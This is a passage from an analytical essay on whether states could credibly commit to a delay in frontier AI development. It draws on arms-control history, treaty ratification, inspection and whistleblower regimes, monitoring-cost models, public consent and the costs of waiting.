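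A state that trusts its ally can spend less on its own defence, so its military spending gives some evidence of that trust. Using data from 1950 to 2001, DiGiuseppe and Poast found that states with democratic defence partners had lower military spending, while states with other partners did not. The result held when they also modelled how states choose their allies.

Other evidence is less favourable to democracies. Gibler and Nieman's *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously* finds that democracies are no more reliable than other allies once the analysis includes how states develop. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, notes that Poland raised its military budget by 60% after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, even though President Biden had pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory. Poland may have doubted that pledge, or wanted to be safe until help arrived. All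 of this research is about friendly states promising to help each other, so it is only indirect evidence about rivals promising to hold back.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to at most 3.67%, far below what a weapon needs. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would take about a year to make enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months.

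The Obama administration treated the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as a political commitment without legal force. It did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, which would have required the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Congress passed a law giving itself time to review and reject the deal. A majority of senators openly opposed it, but it survived because only 58 supported moving to a vote on rejection, two short of the 60 required.

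In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump campaigned against the deal, won the 2016 election and withdrew in May 2018. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, and 63% of Americans polled by CNN that month wanted to stay in. But Trump did not need anyone's consent. Sanctions relief depended on waivers that the president had to renew every few months, so he could end much of it by refusing to sign them.

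None of the three ways of making a promise credible worked. Obama had made the promise, so Trump faced little audience cost for breaking it, and his own campaign promise gave him a reason to leave the deal. No veto player blocked him. The Senate had not ratified the deal, and the review had shown how little support the deal had there.

Iran stayed within the nuclear deal's limits for about a year after the United States left, then exceeded them step by step. By May 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Ali Khamenei was supreme leader throughout the three years between the deal and the US withdrawal, and Iran was the more consistent party in that period. But keeping the same leader does not make a government honest. Before the deal, Iran under Khamenei had secretly built enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow, which outsiders exposed in 2002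 and 2009.

### A treaty that passed

Obama did get one major arms-control treaty through the Senate. New START, which he signed with Russia's president in April 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. The Senate approved it that December with 71 votes, six more than it needed. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, and all 26 votes against came from Republicans. The Senate had approved the original START treaty in 1992 by 93 votes to 6.

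To win those thirteen votes, the administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. The vote also took place after the midterm elections, when moderate Republicans could break with their party more safely. *The Ratification Premium*, by Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz (2018), argues that presidents whom voters see as doves have to concede more than hawks do to get a treaty ratified. Senators' voting records suggest that ideology does not fully explain the opposition to New START. They suggest that more of it is explained by polarisation and electoral politics, which had also affected earlier arms-control treaties.

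Polarisation may affect legislators more than it affects audience costs. *Is There a Trump Effect* describes an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Trump for making a threat and backing down. Voters may still disagree about whether a president should keep his predecessor's commitments, even if they agree that he should keep his own.

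New START outlasted Trump's first term, although he had called it a bad deal. Biden extended it in 2021 for the five years the treaty allowed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Ratification protects a treaty less than the comparison with the Iran deal suggests. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences by 88 to 2 and the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles by 93 to 5. The United States still left the first in 2002. It left the second in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. Neither president asked the Senate for permission. In 1979, the Supreme Court declined to rule on a challenge by members of Congress to President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan.

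Ratification therefore gives a treaty little legal protection from a president who wants to withdraw. It is more useful as evidence of how much support the treaty had when the Senate voted, but this evidence becomes less reliable as the treaty ages. The missile-defence treaty was thirty years old when President George W. Bush withdrew from it.

### Whether American institutions failed

There is a good argument that American institutions worked as designed when the United States left the Iran deal. The Constitution makes treaties hard to enter so that one president cannot bind the country for long without broad support. Obama did not have that support, as his opponents said openly, and voters then elected a president who had promised to leave the deal. Elections would be worth less to voters if they could not change foreign policy. Iran also had accurate warning that the promise was weak,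 which a closed political system might not have given it.

The result still looks like poor government. Trump abandoned a deal that was achieving its main purpose, seven months after his own defence secretary told senators that staying in it was in the national interest. The two-thirds rule also lets 34 senators block a treaty, and they could all come from states that together have less than a tenth of the country's population. The rule can therefore keep a president from making a commitment that most of the public wants.

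The best reading is that liberal institutions worked but left the United States with little ability to make long-term promises. Neither V-Dem nor the World Bank measures that ability directly, so a country could score well on both and still be a risky partner for a ten-year delay. Whether a future withdrawal would be democratic makes little difference to a rival deciding whether to sign.

### Terms for an AI agreement

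An American president could promise a delay on their own authority, submit it as a treaty, or ask both chambers of Congress to approve it by law. The first option, an executive agreement, is the fastest, which matters if the danger is close, but it is also the easiest to abandon. The "joint guardrails" that Trump said he had agreed with Xi would be just as easy to abandon if they remained an understanding between the two leaders. Approval by law needs a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate, which is easier to get than the 67 a treaty needs if every senator votes. In 1972, Congress approved by law an interim agreement with the Soviet Union that froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

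A law would also give the president the clear authority that Truman lacked in the steel mills case. Its limits would still bind companies if a later president left the international agreement, although that president could enforce them weakly. Congress could try to forbid withdrawal. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has ruled on whether this is constitutional. The limits should continue until someone acts to end them, unlike the relief from Iran sanctions, which lapsed unless the president renewed it.

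Cross-party support probably matters more than legal form. Suppose, for illustration, that a delay has to last through two presidential elections, and each has an even chance of producing a president from the party that opposed it. If such a president has a 50% chance of keeping the deal, it has a 75% chance of surviving each election and a 56% chance of surviving both. With intention at 0.9 and control at 0.8, as before, the overall chance of compliance is 41%, well below the original trust threshold of 57%. If both parties had helped write the deal, so that a president from the other party had a 90% chance of keeping it, the overall chance would be 65%. A deal that only one party supports could therefore fail even if the president who made it was completely sincere.

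A president known as a hawk may find that support easier to win. If Kreps, Saunders and Schultz are right, a Republican president who negotiated a delay might need to make fewer concessions to Republican senators, and the deal could attract Democrats whose voters already think AI is developing too fast.

Notice periods limit the damage when a promise fails. In the worked example, a government that held back while its rival rushed got 0.16. If the rival had to announce its withdrawal a year ahead, and the government could restart its own programme in time, they would end up in an open race worth 0.33, leaving the government no worse off than if they had raced from the start. Giving notice also distinguishes an honest withdrawal from secret cheating, so a government's change of mind would not prove that it had lied all along.

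A long notice period can also give voters time to reverse a decision to withdraw. The Paris climate agreement did not let countries give notice of withdrawal in its first three years and then required them to wait another year. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. The country rejoined under Biden about three months later. But Trump had stopped trying to meet the American emissions target as soon as he announced the withdrawal, so the waiting period preserved the country's membership more than its compliance.

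An AI agreement would have to keep its limits binding throughout the notice period for withdrawal, or the departing country could use the time to get ahead. Scher and colleagues' draft would also require that country to give up its large chip clusters. A government that had already decided to leave might refuse, and its rival would need to find out quickly if it did.

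## Letting rivals inspect

A government that has agreed to a delay can check on its rival by spying, or the rival can let inspectors in. Detection lowers the trust threshold, so both sides seem to have good reason to allow inspection. But states have rarely agreed to limit their weapons, and many of the agreements they did make had no inspectors.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the rarity of arms control to a trade-off. Inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. For example, an inspector who visits a missile factory to check for banned missiles may also learn how good the permitted ones are and how best to attack the site. If proving compliance takes more openness than is safe, the two states can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with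 one.

### How much inspection a deal needs

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. In each period a secret effort succeeds with probability *λ*, and if it fails, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. The effort costs *k*. Success leaves the cheat better off by *G* than punishment would. *S* is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discounting of later payoffs, a state complies if

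[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward a state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With illustrative values of *S* = 1, *G* = 5 and *k* = 0.1, if a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watching state must detect at least a third of failed efforts. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, it must detect at least 87.5% of them. This makes a long AI delay harder to sustain, because a breakout becomes quicker as computing power grows.

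Spying is sometimes enough to check that a rival is complying. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspectors, because battleships took years to build in yards that spies could watch. Where spying is not enough, a state has to let its rivals inspect. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle is the other secrets an inspector might find.

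In Iraq, those secrets concerned Saddam Hussein's own safety. Iraq had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspections of his palaces and of the office that had concealed the weapons work, which also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An elected government whose opponents can organise openly would have less to fear from such inspections.

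A well-governed country could still have plenty to hide. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Although Britain had a free press and a parliament, its government believed that other countries did not know how short its supplies were.

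The United States had a similar difficulty in the early 1980s. It proposed inspections at any time and place for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but its officials later realised they could not accept such inspections at American factories. The 1987 treaty used a narrower method, a factory sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military was resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

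### What open institutions change

Coe and Vaynman expect two open states to reach agreements more easily than other pairs. A free press already reports much of what an inspector might find, so a rival can check more without entering the country, and the government has fewer secrets left to protect. It also helps if civilian companies own the sites. Coe and Vaynman leave this prediction for others to test.

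The prediction concerns two open states. When only one side is open, its openness can make an inspection agreement harder to reach, because a government that can learn about its rival from newspapers and public hearings has less reason to offer access in return. During the Cold War, American officials wanted inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted, and they thought their own country's openness put them at a disadvantage.

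AI meets one of Coe and Vaynman's conditions, because companies own most of the large data centres. But these data centres also hold the weights of models that armed forces may use, and an inspector who stole them could give a rival the capability the delay was meant to withhold. Better instruments will not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technologies such as small satellites and AI can improve espionage as well as monitoring. For example, an AI system that can search a company's files for violations could also search them for trade secrets.

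### The Soviet germ programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business but developed weapons from diseases including plague and smallpox. Biopreparat and the army's laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

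In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The American government suspected the truth but could not prove it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who investigated the outbreak, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. His team could not interview victims' families in the city until 1992. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on the same day. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes from the KGB since 1979.

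The West learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to Paris. The British and American governments privately pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in 1991 their experts visited several sites. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, publicly admitted that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He had been the region's Communist Party leader when it happened. That September Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit more sites, but it never opened its main military laboratories to them.

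The Soviet Union, a closed state, hid a huge breach for about fifteen years, and the truth came out mostly as its political system opened. This supports the claim that liberal institutions make cheating harder to hide. But American openness had not reassured the Soviet side. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme with plenty of publicity in 1969, yet Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were still cheating until he toured their sites in December 1991.

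The United States has also resisted inspection under this treaty. In July 2001 it rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that inspections would endanger biodefence work and company secrets without catching cheats. That September the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a CIA effort to build and test a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, but some arms-control experts disagreed. The press gave other countries information about American compliance that the government had wanted to keep from them.

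### Weimar Germany's secret rearmament

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men after the First World War and banned it from having an air force. The Weimar Republic, Germany's first full democracy, broke both rules. *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* (Tscheu, 2026) describes how support for illegal rearmament grew among the republic's elected governments, including one led by the Social Democrats. A lawyer from that party told a court in 1928 that nobody in its parliamentary group seriously opposed the policy.

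Open institutions did expose much of this. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the German army's secret dealings with Soviet Russia. The Social Democratic politician Philipp Scheidemann then denounced them in parliament, and the government fell the next day. In 1927 the collapse of a film company revealed secret funds for naval rearmament. The defence minister later resigned, but neither scandal stopped rearmament.

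Reporting such things could be a crime. In March 1929 the magazine *Die Weltbühne* published an article by Walter Kreiser accusing the army of secretly building an air force. In November 1931 the supreme court sentenced Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to eighteen months in prison. Kreiser fled to France, while Ossietzky served about seven months before an amnesty freed him. In an earlier case, the same court had held that the treaty bound states and not their citizens, whose highest duty was to the good of their own country, so a journalist who exposed a breach of international law could be guilty of treason.

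Tscheu warns against treating this trial as typical. The court convicted journalists of treason in only eleven cases during the republic, and most of those journalists had communist ties. The foreign ministry often had cases against pacifists dropped, because a prosecution suggested that Germany had something to hide. It worried more about Allied voters than about Allied governments, which already knew about most of the rearmament and tolerated some of it.

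Weimar Germany is a strong counterexample to the idea that democracies keep treaties. It is weaker evidence that they can cheat in secret, since the Allies found out. Detection was easier because Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927 and regiments are harder to hide than germ laboratories. The Allies lacked the will to respond. Most Germans also resented the treaty, which the victors had imposed on them, so a democracy that broke a popular AI delay would have a harder time finding courts, newspapers and opposition parties willing to protect the secret.

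### What inspectors could check in AI

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that inspectors could already visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could also follow new ones from the factory. Later chips might prove their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. Inspectors would then not have to enter the building, but the chips would need much better protection against tampering.

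Checking what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could log every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check the log's accuracy. They would need a computing site that both countries trusted with their secrets, which would be difficult to create. Another option is to restrict the connections between small groups of chips, so that they could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

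They survey methods that would mostly take years to develop, but they are still hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. Relying on physical access worsens Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, though, since it also exposes the most secrets. If two governments agreed to a delay in a hurry, they would probably have to accept the most intrusive inspections when they trusted each other least.

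Research ideas are the hardest thing to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every computer cluster that small. But researchers need much more computing power to learn whether an idea works at full scale, so a secret project would become easier to detect as it progressed.

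Scher lists 28 measures that might help and ranks them informally. For secret projects, whistleblowers come first, ahead of spying, interviews with researchers and international search warrants. For known AI companies, the top choice is an AI system that reads all their code and reports only violations. Like the missile sensor, it would reveal little else, but both sides would have to trust it. Other measures, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers, would endanger civil liberties.

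A right to inspect may achieve little if nobody uses it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever demanded one.

Whistleblowers could also become less useful. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need fewer people, so fewer could report it. Governments might monitor AI systems more closely than they could monitor employees, but they would first have to find the systems.

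### Who may tell a rival

The United States has no general law protecting private-sector employees who report wrongdoing, only separate laws for different industries and kinds of offence. Scher recommends copying a programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. That programme would now help an AI employee only if the company had also broken securities law, for example by misleading investors. A Senate bill introduced in May 2025 would protect employees who report AI dangers more generally.

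California's law on frontier AI is more specific, but its main whistleblower protection covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing serious safety risks. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other engineers can rely on California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking, but it would cover reports of a training run forbidden under a delay only if the run were also illegal.

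The European Union gives broader protection. Its 2019 directive covers people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and an employer who punishes a whistleblower has to prove that the report was not the reason. Whistleblowers may also go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office has an anonymous reporting channel. But each member state still sets its own rules on national security and classified information.

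China has no comprehensive whistleblower law. In 2019 its cabinet called for systems to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations, and market regulators can pay informants up to 1 million yuan. This could help the central government supervise its companies, much as the reward hotline did during the CFC-11 crackdown. It would do little for a foreign rival, because the reports go to the Chinese authorities. Anyone who passed the same information abroad would risk prosecution under laws on state secrets and espionage, and China widened its espionage law in 2023.

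The differences are smaller when a government itself is cheating. An American who told a Chinese inspector about a classified AI project could also go to prison, and American courts do not accept the public interest as a defence. Democracies therefore still have Ossietzky's problem. Open institutions are better at exposing a breach by a company than a breach the state has classified.

A treaty could require each country to make it legal to report breaches to the inspectors. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project during the war, proposed something similar for a world without nuclear weapons. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A promise not to prosecute whistleblowers would be more believable from a country whose courts can rule against the government, so liberal institutions would make a clear difference here.

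### What monitoring costs

Gan's model shows how the price of monitoring could limit the length of a delay. Let *m* be the average number of times per month that monitoring would uncover a secret advance. If the other country has *w* months to respond, the chance of catching the advance in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). With the payoffs from Gan's prisoner's dilemma, deterring it requires

*m* ≥ 0.383 ÷ *w*

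The number 0.383 measures how tempting it is to cheat. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and mutual restraint gives each only 1.5 more than an open race, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The monitoring needed reaches that limit when *w* is 6.9 months. If there is less time than that to respond, monitoring takes away more than the agreement adds.

The time to respond shrinks as computing power grows. In the example, the trailing country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After a year of delay it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The catch-up time falls below the 6.9-month limit at month 18.9. By month 24 the necessary monitoring would cost each country 1.8, so both would reject it, though both would still prefer mutual restraint to a race if monitoring cost nothing.

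Other assumptions give very different results:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| It takes two months to restart development | 10.9 |
| Trailing country has equal computing power | Cannot start |

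Equal safety research helps because it makes the delay safer, and so more valuable to both sides. The example stops applying at 31.8 months, because after that too little of the planned 36-month delay is left for a breakout to succeed. The slow-restart result also matters for governance, because a government that needed two months of hearings or votes before it could respond would shorten the agreement by eight months.

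These figures are illustrative, and Gan's standard of deterrence is low, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. At the start of the delay, a 90% chance of catching a cheater would require six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that feared extinction might well want that 90% chance.

The model also counts only the resources spent on monitoring. It leaves out the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe and any free information a country might get from journalists or whistleblowers. Gan does not estimate the value of openness, but the model's formulas allow a rough inference. If openness reduced the resources needed for monitoring by a tenth, the agreement could hold until about month 22 instead of 18.9. With a reduction of a quarter, it could hold until nearly month 27.

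Journalists and whistleblowers in the trailing country could also prolong the agreement. If they had about a one-in-nine chance of exposing a secret project within a year, then together with paid monitoring they would extend it to about month 23.5. The same openness in the leading country would not extend it at all, because in the main example the trailing country's breakout sets the limit. If the United States were ahead, a freer press in China would therefore do more to prolong the agreement than an even freer one in America. This could change if a secret advance by the leader also became quicker during the delay. In one version that Gan tests, the leader then sets the limit, at month 12.4, and its own openness would matter more.

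## Keeping consent while the delay lasts

No government has enough inspectors to watch everyone who could break a delay. Most researchers, investors and voters would have to go along with it voluntarily, and keep doing so for years after the initial alarm had faded.

### Why people comply without force

The political scientist Margaret Levi studied how governments persuade people to fight in wars and pay taxes. She concluded that people consent to burdensome demands if they trust the government and believe that others are doing their share. She calls this contingent consent.

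People are less likely to accept a burden that looks unfair. During the American Civil War, the draft law of 1863 let a man escape service by hiring a substitute or paying $300, roughly a year's wages for a labourer. That July, rioters in New York attacked draft offices and Black residents, and more than 100 people died. Racial hatred drove much of the violence, but the $300 rule was a major grievance, and Congress abolished it for most men a year later. A delay that exempted military AI projects, or one favoured company, would invite a similar complaint.

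Consent that depends on other people's behaviour can also collapse. Suppose a country has ten AI developers. One will comply with a delay whatever the others do, another if at least one other does, another if at least two do, and so on, up to a developer that will comply only if all nine others do. All ten can comply indefinitely, but if the first developer drops out for its own reasons, the most demanding one follows, then the next most demanding, until none complies. A regulator could prevent this by quickly catching and punishing the first breach, so punishment can support consent as well as replace it. Levi's essay *Trustworthy Government* lists the ability to find and punish free-riders as part of what makes a government credible.

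An American company would also be less willing to accept limits if it thought Chinese companies were ignoring theirs. A secret intelligence report might convince the president that China was complying, but it could not reassure the company or voters. The two governments would therefore need to publish at least some of what their inspectors found.

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied why people obey decisions they dislike. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding and shoplifting, and spoke to about half of them again a year later. Whether they saw the authorities as legitimate predicted their behaviour better than their fear of punishment did. That view depended heavily on fair treatment. Tyler explains in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* that people judge a procedure by whether they have a say, whether the decision-maker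 is neutral, and whether officials treat them with respect and seem trustworthy.

The people Tyler surveyed in Chicago reported their own behaviour and had little to gain from most of the offences. A company that expects to earn billions from a forbidden model has a much stronger reason to cheat, however fairly a regulator treats it. Tyler's findings probably apply better to researchers and the public than to companies.

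*Legitimating beliefs* (Levi and Sacks, 2009) found support in surveys from sub-Saharan Africa for a similar idea, that effective and fair governments can win compliance without heavy monitoring or punishment. But *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, 2019) adds that good performance and fair procedure are not always enough, because people also have to accept the reasons a government gives. Those reasons are harder to accept when the benefit is that a disaster never happens, as with flood protection.

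### Trust and capacity during the pandemic

COVID-19 allows a rough test of whether trust matters separately from state capacity, because governments everywhere asked people to accept burdensome restrictions at about the same time. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It adjusted infection rates for factors governments could not quickly change, such as altitude, income and season, then tested whether 28 measures of health care, government and society were associated with the adjusted rates.

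Countries where people trusted the government had fewer infections, and those where people trusted each other had fewer still. If these links were causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by 12.9% (95% interval: 5.7 to 17.8). Doing the same for trust in other people would have cut them by 40.3% (24.3 to 51.4). The second result fits Levi's theory, because people who trust their neighbours have more reason to expect them to follow the rules.

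Less corruption was also associated with fewer infections, though less strongly. But Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link for the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness or V-Dem's index of electoral democracy. A government could therefore score well on both without having the kind of trust that seems to have helped.

There are several reasons for caution:

- Bollyky and colleagues tested each measure by itself, so trust may partly stand in for something else. Countries with little trust between people also tended to have more inequality and corruption.
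- They required very strong evidence before calling a link significant, to allow for the number of tests. A modest benefit from effective government could have gone undetected.
- Their infection figures are estimates. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries recorded their cases more fully, which can make a capable state look worse than a careless one. Bollyky and colleagues corrected for under-reporting, but probably not perfectly.
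- Comparing whole countries cannot show what caused the differences, as they say themselves.

China had the lowest infection rate, at about 1 per 1,000 people, compared with 433 worldwide. It achieved this with strict lockdowns and close local enforcement. In November 2022, a fire in a building in Ürümqi killed ten people. Many believed the lockdown had made it hard for them to escape, and protests spread to several cities. The government dropped most restrictions on 7 December. More contagious variants and a weak economy had already made the policy hard to sustain, so the protests were probably not the only cause. The government had not prepared well for the change, and most outside estimates put the deaths over the next two months above a million. A capable state kept up a very demanding policy for almost three years, about as long as some proposed AI delays, but then ended it abruptly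 and with heavy loss of life.

### The cost of waiting

An AI delay would also harm anyone whom advanced AI could have cured in that time. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by ending ageing. Under these assumptions, launching now gives people a higher life expectancy than never launching, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If waiting makes the launch safer, some delay may be better still.

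A simplified version of his model shows how long. Let *p* be the risk that a launch would kill everyone, and *d* the yearly chance that a living person dies of something else. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if

fall in *p* over the year > *d* × (1 − *p*)

The right side is the chance of dying during the wait and missing a launch that would have succeeded. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year. Bostrom's 40 years imply a *d* of 2.5%, so the first year of waiting lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, while the chance of missing a successful launch is about 2%. The two are equal once the risk has fallen to about 10%, after roughly three years.

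Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high. He uses 0.75%, the share of people who now die each year, which puts the balance at a risk of about 3%, after roughly eight years. His figure is better for a short delay, because most people who will die within 40 years will not die in the next few. It becomes too low if the delay is long, as the people now alive grow older. Counting future generations, as Carlsmith does, would also favour a longer wait.

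Age groups would disagree about how long to wait, which the average doesn't show. An 80-year-old in a rich country has about a 5% chance of dying within a year. On the same assumptions about AI risk, they should want to launch within about half a year, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait much longer. Bostrom argues that, other things equal, old, sick and poor people should prefer an earlier launch. A long delay might therefore look like a policy that favors the young, healthy and well-off, even if it was best on average.

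People may not want what follows from these calculations. Bostrom accepts that an old person may care more about their grandchildren's safety. Carlsmith points out that hardly anyone plans their life around surviving until superintelligence arrives, and it isn't clear that this is a mistake. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström finds Bostrom's position abhorrent. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. The model is best read as a guide to who might turn against a delay if they came to believe in both its benefits and drawbacks.

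The timing of a pause also affects public support. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause, because safety researchers learn most once they can study the real system. He expects safety progress to be very fast for some weeks or months, fast for about a year, and much slower after that. If he is right, each later year of a delay would add less safety while the same number of people died waiting. The public case for the delay would weaken just as people were growing tired of it. If a pause came too early, people might conclude it had been pointless and refuse another.

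Governments could make the wait easier by allowing uses of AI that do not add to the danger. Carlsmith thinks narrower or less independent systems could provide some of the benefits people would otherwise miss, though probably fewer than their advocates hope. Allowing these uses would also reduce the economic cost of the delay. Bostrom warns that a pause could bring recession and pessimism, and that people who see the world as a struggle over limited resources become more hostile to one another.

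### Leaders and followers

States would also bear unequal burdens. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months. A deal could freeze that lead, leaving China permanently second, or set equal limits that let China catch up. Carlsmith points out that if states also had to share technical secrets to judge when development was safe, the United States could lose its lead even if the agreement later collapsed.

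The great naval powers faced a similar choice after the First World War. The United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets they could barely afford. Japan's navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget. In May 1921 the US Senate voted 74 to 0 for Senator William Borah's proposal that the president seek an agreement with Britain and Japan to cut naval building. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference that November by proposing a ten-year halt in building battleships and naming the ships each country should scrap.

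Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. Britain and the United States could each keep up to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000 (a ratio of 5:5:3), and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty stopped most new construction of these ships for ten years and limited new ones to 35,000 tons each. The US Senate approved it by 74 votes to 1.

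Japan's naval planners had wanted 70% of the American tonnage. They thought an attacking fleet needed to be at least one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would fall short of that at 70%, when it would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, but exceed it at 60%, when it would be 1.67 times as large. Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% over the furious objections of his naval adviser, Katō Kanji. He reasoned that Japan could not win a building race against a much richer country. The party government in Tokyo, which wanted to save money, backed him. In return, Britain and the United States agreed not to strengthen their bases in places such as Hong Kong, Guam and the Philippines, which made an attack on Japan harder.

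The halt in battleship building largely held. Apart from two British ships that the treaty allowed, none of the three leading powers began a new battleship until 1937. But the treaty limited the size and guns of cruisers, not their number, so the navies competed to build large cruisers instead. A conference in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruiser limits. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, set those limits and extended the battleship halt to the end of 1936.

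A limit on the computing used to train AI might likewise shift competition to better data and training methods, or to robots, drones and military uses of existing models.

### Why Japan left

The London treaty gave Japan most of what it wanted, including nearly 70% of America's total tonnage in smaller warships and equal tonnage in submarines, but it caused a political crisis. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, whose party had just won a large majority, signed over the objections of the naval general staff. His opponents, including the other main party, accused him of infringing the emperor's command of the armed forces. A nationalist shot him in November 1930, and he died the following year.

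The army seized Manchuria in 1931 without the cabinet's approval. In May 1932 naval officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi, which ended government by party leaders. Over the next two years the navy's hardliners forced out many of the admirals who had supported the treaties. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. Admiral Okada Keisuke, who was prime minister when Japan gave notice, had helped get the London treaty accepted in 1930 but did not stop the withdrawal.

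There are three common explanations, and each accounts for part of what happened:

- **Cost.** The expense of a naval race helps explain why Japan joined, but not why it left. The military's share of the budget rose from under a third in 1931 to nearly half in 1936. Takahashi Korekiyo, who had been prime minister when Japan signed the Washington treaty, resisted the increases as finance minister until army rebels murdered him in February 1936.
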